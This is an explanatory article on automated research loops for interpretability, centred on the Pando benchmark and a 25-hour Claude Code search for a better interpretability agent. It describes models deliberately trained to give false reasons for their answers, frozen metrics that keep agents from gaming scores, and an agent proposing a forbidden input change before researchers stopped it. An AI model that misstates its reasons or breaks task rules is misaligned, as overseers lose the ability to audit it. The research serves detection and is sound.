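# Automated research loops for AI interpretability: how much automated experiment search improves on hand-designed baselines

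## Automated research loops and the baselines they must beat

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In much of this work, a researcher guesses what some part of the network does, designs a test and revises the guess based on the result. An automated research loop, also called autoresearch, has an agent run this cycle. The agent is a language model that can write and run code. It proposes an experiment or a code change, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next, often dozens of times without a person choosing the next step. Most experiments on whether this produces better interpretability than simple hand-designed methods date from 2026.

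### One turn of the loop

The usual automated research loop needs a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one file that the agent may edit, according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). The agent may not edit the dataset or the metric, so it cannot raise its score by changing the test.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better network architectures. The agent has to read a research log at the start of every session. Before running anything, it writes down its next hypothesis, including the motivation, the related literature, the exact change, and the parameter and compute budget. It then runs one experiment and compares the result with the "champion", the best version so far. If the score is better, the agent commits the change to version control and the new version becomes the champion. If not, it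 reverts the change and tests the next hypothesis on the same champion.

*Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) applied much the same cycle to software that reconstructs images from CT scans. The agent first states what failed in the previous run, then changes only one thing, so a change in the score can be traced to a change in the code. A person supervised the loop, set its targets and moved the agent between problems, so loops called "automated" vary in how much people are involved.

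The procedure is a form of hill climbing, so it discards a change that lowers the score now even if that change would have allowed a larger gain later. Because it judges changes only by score, it also treats a lucky result the same as a real improvement, which matters a good deal when scores are noisy.

### Where the current form came from

Karpathy (2026) released *autoresearch*, the template for current loops, in March 2026. It is built around three files. The first holds the data preparation and the evaluation, and stays fixed. The agent edits the second, which holds the model and its training code. The human edits the third, which holds plain-language instructions. Every run trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and is scored on a single number, validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower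 is better. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable and allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that improved training, a success rate of under 3%. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes sped up training by 11%. Karpathy had already spent months tuning this setup by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, but the agent still found adjustments he had missed.

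Some critics replied that this was AutoML under another name. AutoML is an older family of methods that also searches over model designs and settings by repeated experiment, usually using random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose the next candidate. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that an agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet, and that older architecture search was useless by comparison. The two methods do generate candidates differently, but only running both on the same budget could show how much of the gain comes from that difference.

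Outside interpretability, agents have beaten hand-built work in at least one case. The agents in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* started from an empty stub and had to write a program that aligns text with Quran recitations. The best program outperformed a pipeline that engineers had refined over months by about a factor of ten on held-out data, and replaced it in the production application. That task has a fast, objective score, as do some interpretability tasks but not others. Karpathy expects weaker results on softer tasks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

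### Earlier automation in interpretability

Language models were explaining other networks well before the term "autoresearch" existed, though at first in a single pass. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons of the older model GPT-2. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is the numerical value it takes for each piece of input. The method has three steps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text along with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation of the neuron. It then uses that explanation to simulate the neuron's activations. Finally, the explanation is scored by how closely the simulated activations match the real ones.

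The method covered all 307,200 neurons, but OpenAI's announcement of the work, under the same title, reported that most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, which suggests that loops could help. Even high-scoring explanations described only what a neuron correlates with, not the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

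The next step was to let the model choose its own experiments. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA, an agent for studying image-recognition networks. MAIA used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, to write Python programs that called ready-made tools. One tool found the 15 real images that activated a neuron most. Others generated a new image from a text prompt or edited an existing one, so MAIA could test whether a neuron that responded to bow ties did so on a pet as well as on a child. To limit confirmation bias, the researchers also let MAIA ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hadn't seen the earlier experiments to describe what a set of images had in common.

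Researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks, against human experts and against MILAN, an earlier model that labels a neuron from a fixed set of images without interaction. The test measured whether a description predicts the neuron's behaviour on new images. For each description, a language model wrote seven image prompts that should excite the neuron and seven that should not. The three sources of descriptions together gave 42 prompts per neuron. Another language model then picked from this pool the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it least, an image generator drew them, and the researchers recorded the activations. MAIA's descriptions beat MILAN's in all three networks and often matched those of the experts, who used the same tools to describe a quarter of the neurons.

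This comparison is weaker evidence for iteration than it looks, because MAIA had a much more general model, an image generator and repeated attempts, all of which MILAN lacked, and their effects cannot be separated. Rott Shaham and colleagues also found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. A successor agent, SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can write free-form code, reuse variables from its earlier experiments and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

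### Method search and investigation

Research loops in interpretability yield one of two products. In a method search, the product is a better interpretability method, and a numerical score decides which version survives. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a search of this kind. A research agent, Claude Code, repeatedly rewrote an interpretability agent, which is the program that gathers evidence about a model and predicts its behaviour. The score was the accuracy of the predictions. (Other authors use "interpretability agent" more loosely, for any agent that studies a network, MAIA included.)

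An investigation produces an explanation of one model or one of its components. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that works out what single components of a language model do. In each round, it analyses the previous results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes new experiments with a reason for each. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. HYVE, the system in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), commits to one claim at a time and states in advance which result would refute it. If the claim is refuted, HYVE keeps it in view and proposes another. *Mechanist* (2026) divides the work among four agents, for hypotheses, experiments, verification and iteration, and gives them a library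 of 32 interpretability methods.

An investigation has no metric comparable to bits per byte. The agent judges for itself whether the evidence supports its claim, and researchers must grade the finished explanation another way, such as by comparing it with what human experts wrote or checking whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Investigations are therefore the harder of the two to evaluate, and Karpathy's doubt about softer domains applies mostly to them.

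### What an agent can look at

Black-box access to a model means access to only its inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers learned in training), the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would change another. Gradient attribution scores each part of an input by how strongly a small change in that part would change the model's output.

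The logit lens decodes the network's state at an intermediate layer as though that layer were the last. Haklay and colleagues write it as

$$p_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(l)})\right)$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the internal state at layer $l$ and word position $t$, LN is the network's final normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts internal states into a score for every item in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the output is a provisional guess at the next word.

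In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and looks at how the output changes. A large change suggests that the component carries information the answer depends on. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a particular task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information between word positions, or MLPs, which process it at each position.

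Two other tools are extra networks trained on a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations. For example, an agent could use a probe to check whether a model's activations reveal a person's gender.

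### What makes a baseline fair

A loop's best score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Even then, a difference in scores can have several causes at once, as in the MAIA experiment. A fair baseline gets the same data and budget as whatever the loop produces, and uses the same language model to read the evidence.

When Zhong and colleagues compared interpretability tools, they gave every method the same ten inputs with the studied model's answers. GPT-5.1 turned the available evidence into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the 90 remaining inputs. Only the tool's output differed between methods, so a difference in accuracy could not come from a stronger model reading the evidence or from a better prompt.

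They put particular weight on the black-box comparison. If plain questioning would already reveal a behaviour, a white-box tool can seem to work while adding nothing, a problem that they call the elicitation confounder. They also give a bound. Let $D$ be the list of inputs and answers, $V$ any explanation that the model gives in words, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Write $A_0$ for the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ for the best that it could reach with $W$ as well. The most that the tool can add is then limited:

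$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If it is zero, the tool cannot help an ideal predictor. But real language models overlook patterns even in ten examples, so a tool may help them by pointing out something that was already there. A measured gain over black-box prompting is therefore good evidence that a tool is useful, but somewhat weaker evidence that it found anything hidden.

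Tuning budgets are harder to equalise for a loop than for a single tool. An agent that tries dozens of variants has dozens of chances to find a good one, while a hand-designed method may be tested with no tuning beyond its original design. Ideally, someone would tune the baseline for as long as the agent tuned its candidate.

A common baseline for a method search is a simple hand-designed method, often gradient attribution, because a search that cannot beat it isn't worth running. For an investigation, the baseline is a single pass without iteration. Haklay and colleagues ran all their tools on ten prompts, using randomly sampled counterfactual prompts for the patching, and gave Claude Opus 4.1 all the output at once. Their iterating agent used the same model, so the comparison mostly measures how much choosing experiments and revising hypotheses helps.

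The remaining baseline, black-box prompting, shows how much one could learn from the model's answers alone, including its explanations of itself. It can be hard to beat. Activation oracles are among the more ambitious white-box tools. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, describes them as systems trained to answer users' questions about a model's activations. But according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they have given interpretability agents no clear gains in practice.

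The loop's best result must also beat the simple method, the single pass or black-box prompting on a held-out test, which uses data, models or questions that played no part in choosing that result. A loop that keeps whatever scores best on one dataset tends to find something that suits that dataset, so the development score overstates how well it works. Karpathy's original run meets part of this standard, since the 20 changes also sped up a larger model than the one the agent had tuned. But nobody in Kahn's account gave an AutoML system the same two days for comparison.

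## Gradient attribution on models with planted decision rules

Gradient attribution is hard to evaluate on an ordinary model because nobody knows the true reason for the model's behaviour. Pando, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in April 2026, avoids this problem by using 720 small language models, each with a planted decision rule that the researchers know exactly. A tool does well if its output helps someone predict decisions the model has not yet shown.

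### The planted rules

Each model answers a yes-or-no question about an item with ten named fields. Five fields are numbers, and five take one of two values, such as new or used. Across the three scenarios, the questions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request violates a safety policy. In the car scenario, the fields include brand, condition, fuel economy and price.

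The rule is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a yes or a no. A tree of depth $d$ depends on exactly $d$ of the ten fields. Every path tests all $d$ of them, though the order and thresholds can vary between branches. At depth 1, the whole rule might be "yes if the car is used". At depth 4, the deepest in the benchmark, the tree has 15 tests and 16 endpoints.

Zhong and colleagues planted each rule by fine-tuning (further training) Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a chat model from Google with about two billion parameters. They trained each model on 100,000 examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The examples came in about 1,000 phrasings, and the test used a new one. Each model had to follow its rule on more than 95% of new inputs. About one in ten failed, and the researchers discarded and retrained those.

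### Faithful, missing and misleading explanations

The models also differ in how they explain their answers. One third of the models learned to add the true reason after each answer, and another third learned to answer only yes or no. The remaining third learned to give the right answer with a wrong reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. For example, a model's answers about policy violations might depend on the oversight level, logging and estimated risk, while its stated reasons cite the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's trust score.

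The researchers elicit an explanation by prefilling the model's reply with its known answer and the word "because", then letting it continue for ten tokens (words or pieces of words). This is the black-box baseline that white-box tools have to outperform.

The bound on what a white-box tool can add, $A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2}$, shows why the type of explanation matters. Suppose the probability of a yes answer, given the examples, the explanation and the new input, is $p$. An ideal predictor picks the more likely answer, so it is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The tool's output changes $p$ to $p'$, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average of $|p' - p|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average to $\sqrt{I/2}$.

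When the explanation states the true rule, $I$, the tool's extra information about the model's next answer, is close to zero and the tool has almost nothing to add. When the explanation is missing or misleading, there is more room, but the bound doesn't say much about how large the gain will be. A tool that supplies just 0.0044 nats of information could already add up to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer holds about 0.69 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

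### The gradient score for a field

For an input $x$, Zhong and colleagues first take the difference between the logits (the raw scores before the softmax) for the two possible answers:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{yes}}(x) - \mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{no}}(x)$$

The model represents each input token $t$ as an embedding $e_t$, which is a list of numbers. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to each embedding. The length of that gradient is the token's score, $s_t$. A field such as the price usually covers several tokens, so the field's score $S_f$ is the sum over the set $T_f$ of its tokens:

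$$s_t(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2, \qquad S_f(x) = \sum_{t \in T_f} s_t(x)$$

GPT-5.1 writes the rule. Its prompt includes the scores for each of the ten labelled inputs, the average scores, and a note that fields with higher scores are more likely to be part of the rule.

The score is a length and has no sign, so it can show that fuel economy matters but not whether high or low values favour a yes. It also doesn't show where the threshold lies. Summing over tokens favours fields with many tokens, which may be why price averaged 45.6 in models whose rules ignored it, higher than colour's 25.8 in models whose rules used it. Both fields still scored much higher when they were part of the rule, with price rising from 45.6 to 211.0 and colour from 8.4 to 25.8.

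### What relevance patching changes

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the forward pass of this procedure and changes the backward pass. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it as a cheap approximation to activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. An older shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient. Let $a$ be the activation on the original prompt, $a'$ the activation on the second prompt, and $L$ the chosen measure of the output. Attribution patching (AtP) and RelP then estimate the component's effect as

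$$\hat{c}_{\mathrm{AtP}} = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \hat{c}_{\mathrm{RelP}} = (a' - a)^{\top}\rho$$

with both estimates averaged over many pairs of prompts.

The new term $\rho$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output backwards through a network and divide it among the parts that contributed. The rules for doing so aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, RelP takes the gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass but a modified backward pass. The main modifications are these:

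- A normalisation layer divides the network's state by a measure of its spread. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- An attention head mixes information from different positions using weights that themselves depend on the input. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- Activation functions such as GELU multiply a value $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so the derivative is just $\Phi(x)$.
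- Where the network multiplies two signals, crediting each with the whole product would count it twice. RelP halves the gradient.

The changes are meant to reduce noise. An ordinary gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small change, which in a deep, highly non-linear network can differ greatly from the effect of replacing an activation entirely. Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP's. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

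Pando has no second prompt, so Zhong and colleagues use only RelP's modified backward pass and otherwise compute $S_f$ as before. RelP's success at approximating activation patching is therefore only indirect evidence that it should work here. The 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also tested RelP with Llama 3.1 on a standard benchmark for locating circuits, and reported that it works well both for links between large components and for fine-grained features.

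### How much each tool helps

Accuracy is the share of the 90 unseen inputs on which GPT-5.1's rule correctly predicts the model's answer. Always guessing the more common answer would score about 50%.

Field F1 checks only whether the rule names the right fields. Precision is the share of the named fields that really affect the model's decisions, recall is the share of the fields affecting them that the rule names, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

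$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

The table gives Zhong and colleagues' averages over all depths and scenarios, in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points for accuracy and ±3 to 4 points for F1.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, misleading | Field F1, no explanations |
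|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

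On models that give no explanations, providing the gradient along with the examples raises accuracy by 2.9 points over the examples alone, and providing RelP raises it by 4.7. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing add nothing. Several other ways of selecting SAE features scored within about two points of one another. Circuit tracing builds a graph of how features influence one another on the way from input to output. The researchers filtered its long output and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, so circuit tracing may have failed partly because GPT-5.1 had too much to read.

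The intervals for the gradient and the examples alone overlap, which makes the difference look less certain than it is. All methods ran on the same models and inputs, and much of the spread comes from mixing easy and hard rules. A paired comparison of two methods on each model would remove that part of the spread.

Asking the model through prefilling works best when the explanations are faithful, scoring 81.8%. RelP scores 79.4% without using any explanation. Misleading explanations lower the prefilling score to 73.1%, which is below the score for the examples alone, and GPT-5.1 then includes the false fields in its rules more often than chance.

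Prefilling also scores slightly above the examples alone on models that were never trained to explain their decisions. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a personal recap by one of the benchmark's authors, notes that asking these models for a reason sometimes reveals relevant information. The condition without explanations is therefore not completely free of explanatory information.

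Accuracy falls steeply as the rules get deeper. RelP beats using the examples alone by 6.5 points at depth 2 but by only 3.6 at depth 4, where its accuracy is 60.8%. Copying the answer of the most similar labelled example scores 59.0% at that depth. Ten examples cannot cover all 16 endpoints of a depth-4 tree, so no method has much chance of recovering the whole rule.

On field F1, by contrast, RelP's lead over the examples alone grows from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 points at depth 4. At depth 4, about 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 names with RelP are correct, compared with 50% with the examples alone, but even with RelP its rules miss more than half of the relevant fields. Gradient scores help GPT-5.1 find the right fields, but much of that help is lost when it must also work out thresholds and combinations from ten examples.

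The gains are largest when examples are scarce. With three labelled inputs instead of ten, RelP scores about 10 points higher than the examples alone on models with missing or misleading explanations. The gap narrows as the examples increase to 50, but the ranking of the methods stays much the same.

### A search that uses only the examples

The tree search in the table's last row, which uses neither a language model nor white-box information, makes these gains look smaller. It samples 200,000 candidate trees of depths 1 to 4, discards those that contradict any of the ten labelled examples, and labels each new input by a vote among the remaining trees. If fewer than five trees remain, it guesses the more common label. Zhong and colleagues' code page lists embedding gradients as this baseline's tool, but the paper describes a search that uses only the labelled examples.

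This search scores 77.1% on models without explanations, 2.1 points above GPT-5.1 with the same examples and 0.8 points below GPT-5.1 with gradients. On models with misleading explanations, it scores 78.5%, ahead of the gradient and 0.2 points behind RelP. The ten examples evidently contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracts from them. Gradient attribution may therefore work partly by helping GPT-5.1 interpret the examples, and a better black-box method could provide the same help.

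The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1 because the search assumes in advance that the rule is a shallow decision tree, while GPT-5.1 is asked only for a pattern. The search also takes its candidate thresholds from the values in the test inputs. On a real model, nobody would know what form the rule takes, so this baseline would not be available. Gradient attribution is also better than the search at naming fields, with an F1 of 73.6% for the plain gradient and 78.4% for RelP, against 68.0% for the search. The evidence for gradients as a white-box signal is therefore stronger for finding which fields matter than for predicting decisions.

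### Why gradients carry the signal

Zhong and colleagues took each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models and measured how much of the variation came from three sources: which field was scored, what value it had, and whether it was part of that model's rule. Only the third source helps to recover the rule. The table gives the share of variance that each source explains, and the second and third columns show what each source adds to the ones before it.

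| Score | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE features, most active | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE features, favouring rare ones | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variation in RelP's scores reflects whether the field matters to the decision. For the plain gradient, the share is about a fifth, and around three quarters of the variation comes from none of the three sources, which fits the idea that ordinary gradients are noisy. The logit lens scores mostly reflect which field is being scored. "Price" gets a higher logit than "brand" almost regardless of whether the model uses either.

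A second test measured AUC on all ten fields. AUC is the probability that a field scores higher in a randomly chosen case where it is part of the rule than in one where it isn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RelP averaged 0.90 and the gradient 0.85, and neither fell below about 0.79 on any field. The SAE methods scored 0.50 to 0.51. The logit lens also averaged 0.50, but it scored 0.22 for colour, which means it usually gave colour a lower score when colour was part of the rule.

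In one example, the model's rule was to buy a car if it was used, and the input described a used BMW. RelP scored condition highest at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82, with colour last at 0.91. The logit lens showed "yes" among the leading tokens from the middle layers onward, but the label had already given GPT-5.1 that answer. SAE features selected for their relevance to cars included descriptions of BMWs, model years and the condition of items. These features describe what is in the input, so they appear whether or not the decision depends on it. Condition came up in the selected features 110 times on average in models whose rules ignored it, compared with 123 times in models whose rules used it.

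Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the tools show how the model represents the task, while gradients show how it reaches the decision. This fits how the tools work. A gradient measures how the answer responds to a change in the input, which is close to what it means for a field to matter, whereas the logit lens and a list of active features describe the model's state without testing what depends on it. This distinction doesn't fully explain the results for the SAE features that the researchers ranked by gradient, which had no strong bias towards particular fields but still carried almost no information about the rule.

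### How far the results extend

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's limits. The rules are synthetic, the fields have explicit labels, and all the models are versions of one 2B model. The tester cannot choose which inputs to ask about, whereas a real auditor would pick ones that distinguish between competing hypotheses. Accuracy also depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses a tool's output, which is one reason for reporting field F1 and the direct tests of the scores.

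Some of these choices favour gradients. In the recap *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, the author trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, because every field that matters corresponds to a few tokens. That layout suits summing gradients over tokens, which would be less useful if a model's decision depended on, say, the tone of a whole conversation. According to the recap, the team did not tune the logit lens, SAEs or circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, partly because of cost and partly because training SAEs on relevant data could have leaked extra input-output pairs to them. These tools may therefore have missed changes that fine-tuning made.

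The phrasing of the inputs also affects the gain. In a further test on car-purchase models without explanations, the researchers trained and tested one group of models on a single fixed sentence format. For that group, the gradient beat the examples alone by only 0.5 points, and RelP beat them by 2.2. When the inputs were a plain list of fields and values, the gradient had the larger lead, at 6.3 points to RelP's 5.2.

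A more serious concern is that the fine-tuning damaged the models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanations, each on the same rule and from the same starting model, with direct preference optimisation. This method teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating a single correct answer. The released Pando models kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and a language model could easily tell their reasoning on school maths problems from the original's. Retraining recovered much of what they had lost.

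Wang and colleagues then ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved more at recovering a model's rule when the model's general knowledge and chat quality had improved more. Together, changes in their quality measures explained about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's gains. In one example, a released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so damage can weaken black-box questioning too. This correlation doesn't establish that the logit lens would catch up with gradients on healthier models, but some of the failures on Pando may come from how the models were made.

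Zhong and colleagues had looked for a related problem by mixing general text into the training data, and concluded that it did not help the white-box tools, though their results leave some room for doubt. On rules of depths 1 to 3, the logit lens and the examples alone scored about the same without mixing, at 80.0% and 80.3%. When web text made up a fifth of the training data, the logit lens scored 82.8% and the examples alone 78.4%. This difference could be noise, since each condition had only 60 models. The gradient and RelP still scored higher, at 85.9% and 87.0%.

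Gradient attribution may also not remain the strongest simple baseline for long. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which components to keep instead of reading their importance from gradients. The method scored higher than integrated gradients, a gradient method that takes more compute, on all ten of the paper's circuit-finding tasks for attention heads and MLPs. It also beat AttnLRP, which uses relevance propagation as RelP does. Those tasks test finding components inside a model, so the results may not carry over to naming input fields. Among the tools that Zhong and colleagues tested, RelP remains the strongest on models that don't explain themselves truthfully, and its 80.7% on car-purchase models without explanations is the baseline for their automated search.

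## A 25-hour automated search for a better interpretability agent

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an automated research loop could improve on RelP, a hand-designed method. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an interpretability agent and asked it to make that agent's predictions on Pando more accurate. Claude Code wrote 78 versions of the agent in about 25.5 hours, which cost roughly $600 in API fees. The final version scored 82.7% on car-purchase models without explanations, 2.0 points above RelP.

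### What Claude Code could change

Like the methods in the main benchmark, the interpretability agent uses GPT-5.1 to write the rule and GPT-4.1 to apply it. According to Zhong and colleagues' online recap, Claude Code could modify prompts and add or combine techniques, but had to work with the given inputs. At one point it proposed altering field values to see how the model's answer would change. The researchers told it that this would break the rule against new or modified inputs.

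Research loops usually confine the agent to one file. Here the researchers also let Claude Code edit shared library files, including the one with GPT-5.1's instructions. The search therefore lacked one of the main benchmark's controls, that every method receive the same instructions.

Claude Code had three sets of models to test on, all of them car-purchase models that had learned no explanations:

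- a quick set of 4 models, which took about 4 minutes
- a calibration set of 40 models, which took about 35 minutes
- a holdout set of 66 models that the search had not used

It started with the quick set, then switched to the calibration set after noticing that rerunning the same code could change the score by several points. Later it ran each version on the calibration set several times. It used the holdout set only twice, at experiment 35 and at the end, and Zhong and colleagues state that those results did not guide its decisions.

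The switch slowed the search. Claude Code ran 21 experiments in the first 3 hours and 44 minutes, 28 in the next 7 hours or so, and 29 in the last 15 hours. If each calibration run took 35 minutes and none overlapped, only about 43 would fit into the whole search, so the quick set probably decided what happened to many of the 78 versions.

### The changes it kept

The researchers started the search with a strong agent that used both prefilled explanations and plain gradients, each of which had done well alone. The explanations could be up to 20 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 78.0%.

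| Time | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 78.0% |
| 5 min | RelP instead of plain gradients | +0.8 points |
| 52 min | Comparison of field values for yes and no answers | +0.7 points |
| 3 h 44 min | Candidate rules | First version to beat RelP on the calibration set |
| 7 h 21 min | Five-step prompt | Not given |
| 7 h 56 min | "Start simple" instruction | +0.6 points |
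| 14 h 41 min | Gradient-guided prefill | Not given |
| 21 h 21 min | Top four fields only, shorter prefill | Not given |
| 25 h 32 min | Bug fix | None; 83.4% on the calibration set |

Switching to RelP took five minutes because the benchmark's code already included it. A calibration run takes seven times as long, so the 0.8-point gain was probably measured on the quick set, unless Claude Code measured it again later.

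The next change added a section comparing each field's values between the cars the model accepted and the cars it rejected. The final agent's prompt doesn't have this section, so a later version seems to have dropped it.

Claude Code took a bigger step when it added candidate rules, after a researcher urged it to try something more radical. The agent looks for the best one-field rule for each of the five fields with the highest attribution scores. For a numeric field, it tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the ten examples, and for a two-valued field, it tries each value. If at least three fields have scores above 15% of the highest, it then gives GPT-5.1 these rules with their accuracy on the ten examples.

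The five-step prompt replaced a short request to describe the rule concisely. GPT-5.1 had to find the important fields from the attribution scores, work out thresholds from the input values and the model's stated reasons, write a rule, check it against all ten examples and revise it, and then output only the rule. The "start simple" change, 35 minutes later, was an instruction to begin with one or two fields and add more only if needed.

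The next improvement, gradient-guided prefill, came nearly seven hours later. The agent computes attribution scores before asking the model for a reason. If the top field scores more than 1.5 times as high as the second, the agent names that field in the prefilled text (for example, "yes, because the price"), and the model completes the sentence.

The last substantial change reduced the evidence given to GPT-5.1. It now received only the four highest-scoring fields for each input instead of all ten, and the model's reasons were limited to 10 tokens instead of 20. A final bug fix removed a formatting header that the agent could misread as an eleventh field. The fix had no effect on the calibration set, whose inputs lacked that header.

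The score rose 5.4 points, from 78.0% to 83.4%, and the three reported gains account for 2.1 of those points. The other 3.3 points presumably came from the four changes with no individually reported gain, though some of the rise may be noise, and the first score may come from a different set of models. Zhong and colleagues did not rerun the final agent with each change removed in turn, so it is unclear which changes the agent needs.

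### What didn't work

Claude Code discarded more than 45 other attempts. Many of them tried to add another white-box signal:

- SAE features, selected by activation, by rarity or by gradient
- attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each earlier position
- hidden states, the network's internal activations
- the logit lens, and the backward lens, which decodes gradients into vocabulary items in a similar way
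- activation probes

Others changed how the agent questioned the model or chose its evidence. Claude Code tried sampling several continuations of the same prefilled text, prefilling counterfactual statements, using diversity sampling and rewording the prompts in many ways.

Midway through, after a researcher had encouraged ideas from first principles, the search spent 4.5 hours testing SAE features, attention weights, hidden states and probes. All of them lowered the score. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the search found no new kind of signal.

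This agrees with the main benchmark, where SAE features and the logit lens added nothing to the ten examples. It is only partly independent evidence, because the search used the same kind of models and the same GPT-5.1. The test was also slightly different, because Claude Code added each signal to an agent that already had RelP. A signal could therefore fail by repeating what RelP had shown or by making the prompt longer. The second explanation is plausible because one of the changes Claude Code kept was to show fewer fields and shorter reasons.

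### From attribution scores to a rule

Zhong and colleagues print the final agent's prompts for two models. The first model's planted rule depends only on fuel economy. Of the ten cars in the examples, it accepted the four that get 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon (mpg) and rejected the six that get between 35 and 59.

RelP gives fuel economy the highest score on the cars that the model rejected. On one with 35 mpg, fuel economy scores 43.1 and horsepower is second at 17.0. The scores are less clear on the accepted cars. On the one with 30 mpg, price scores 6.5, horsepower 6.0, year 5.5 and fuel economy only 2.5. Averaged over all ten cars, fuel economy still leads with 20.74, about twice horsepower's 9.84.

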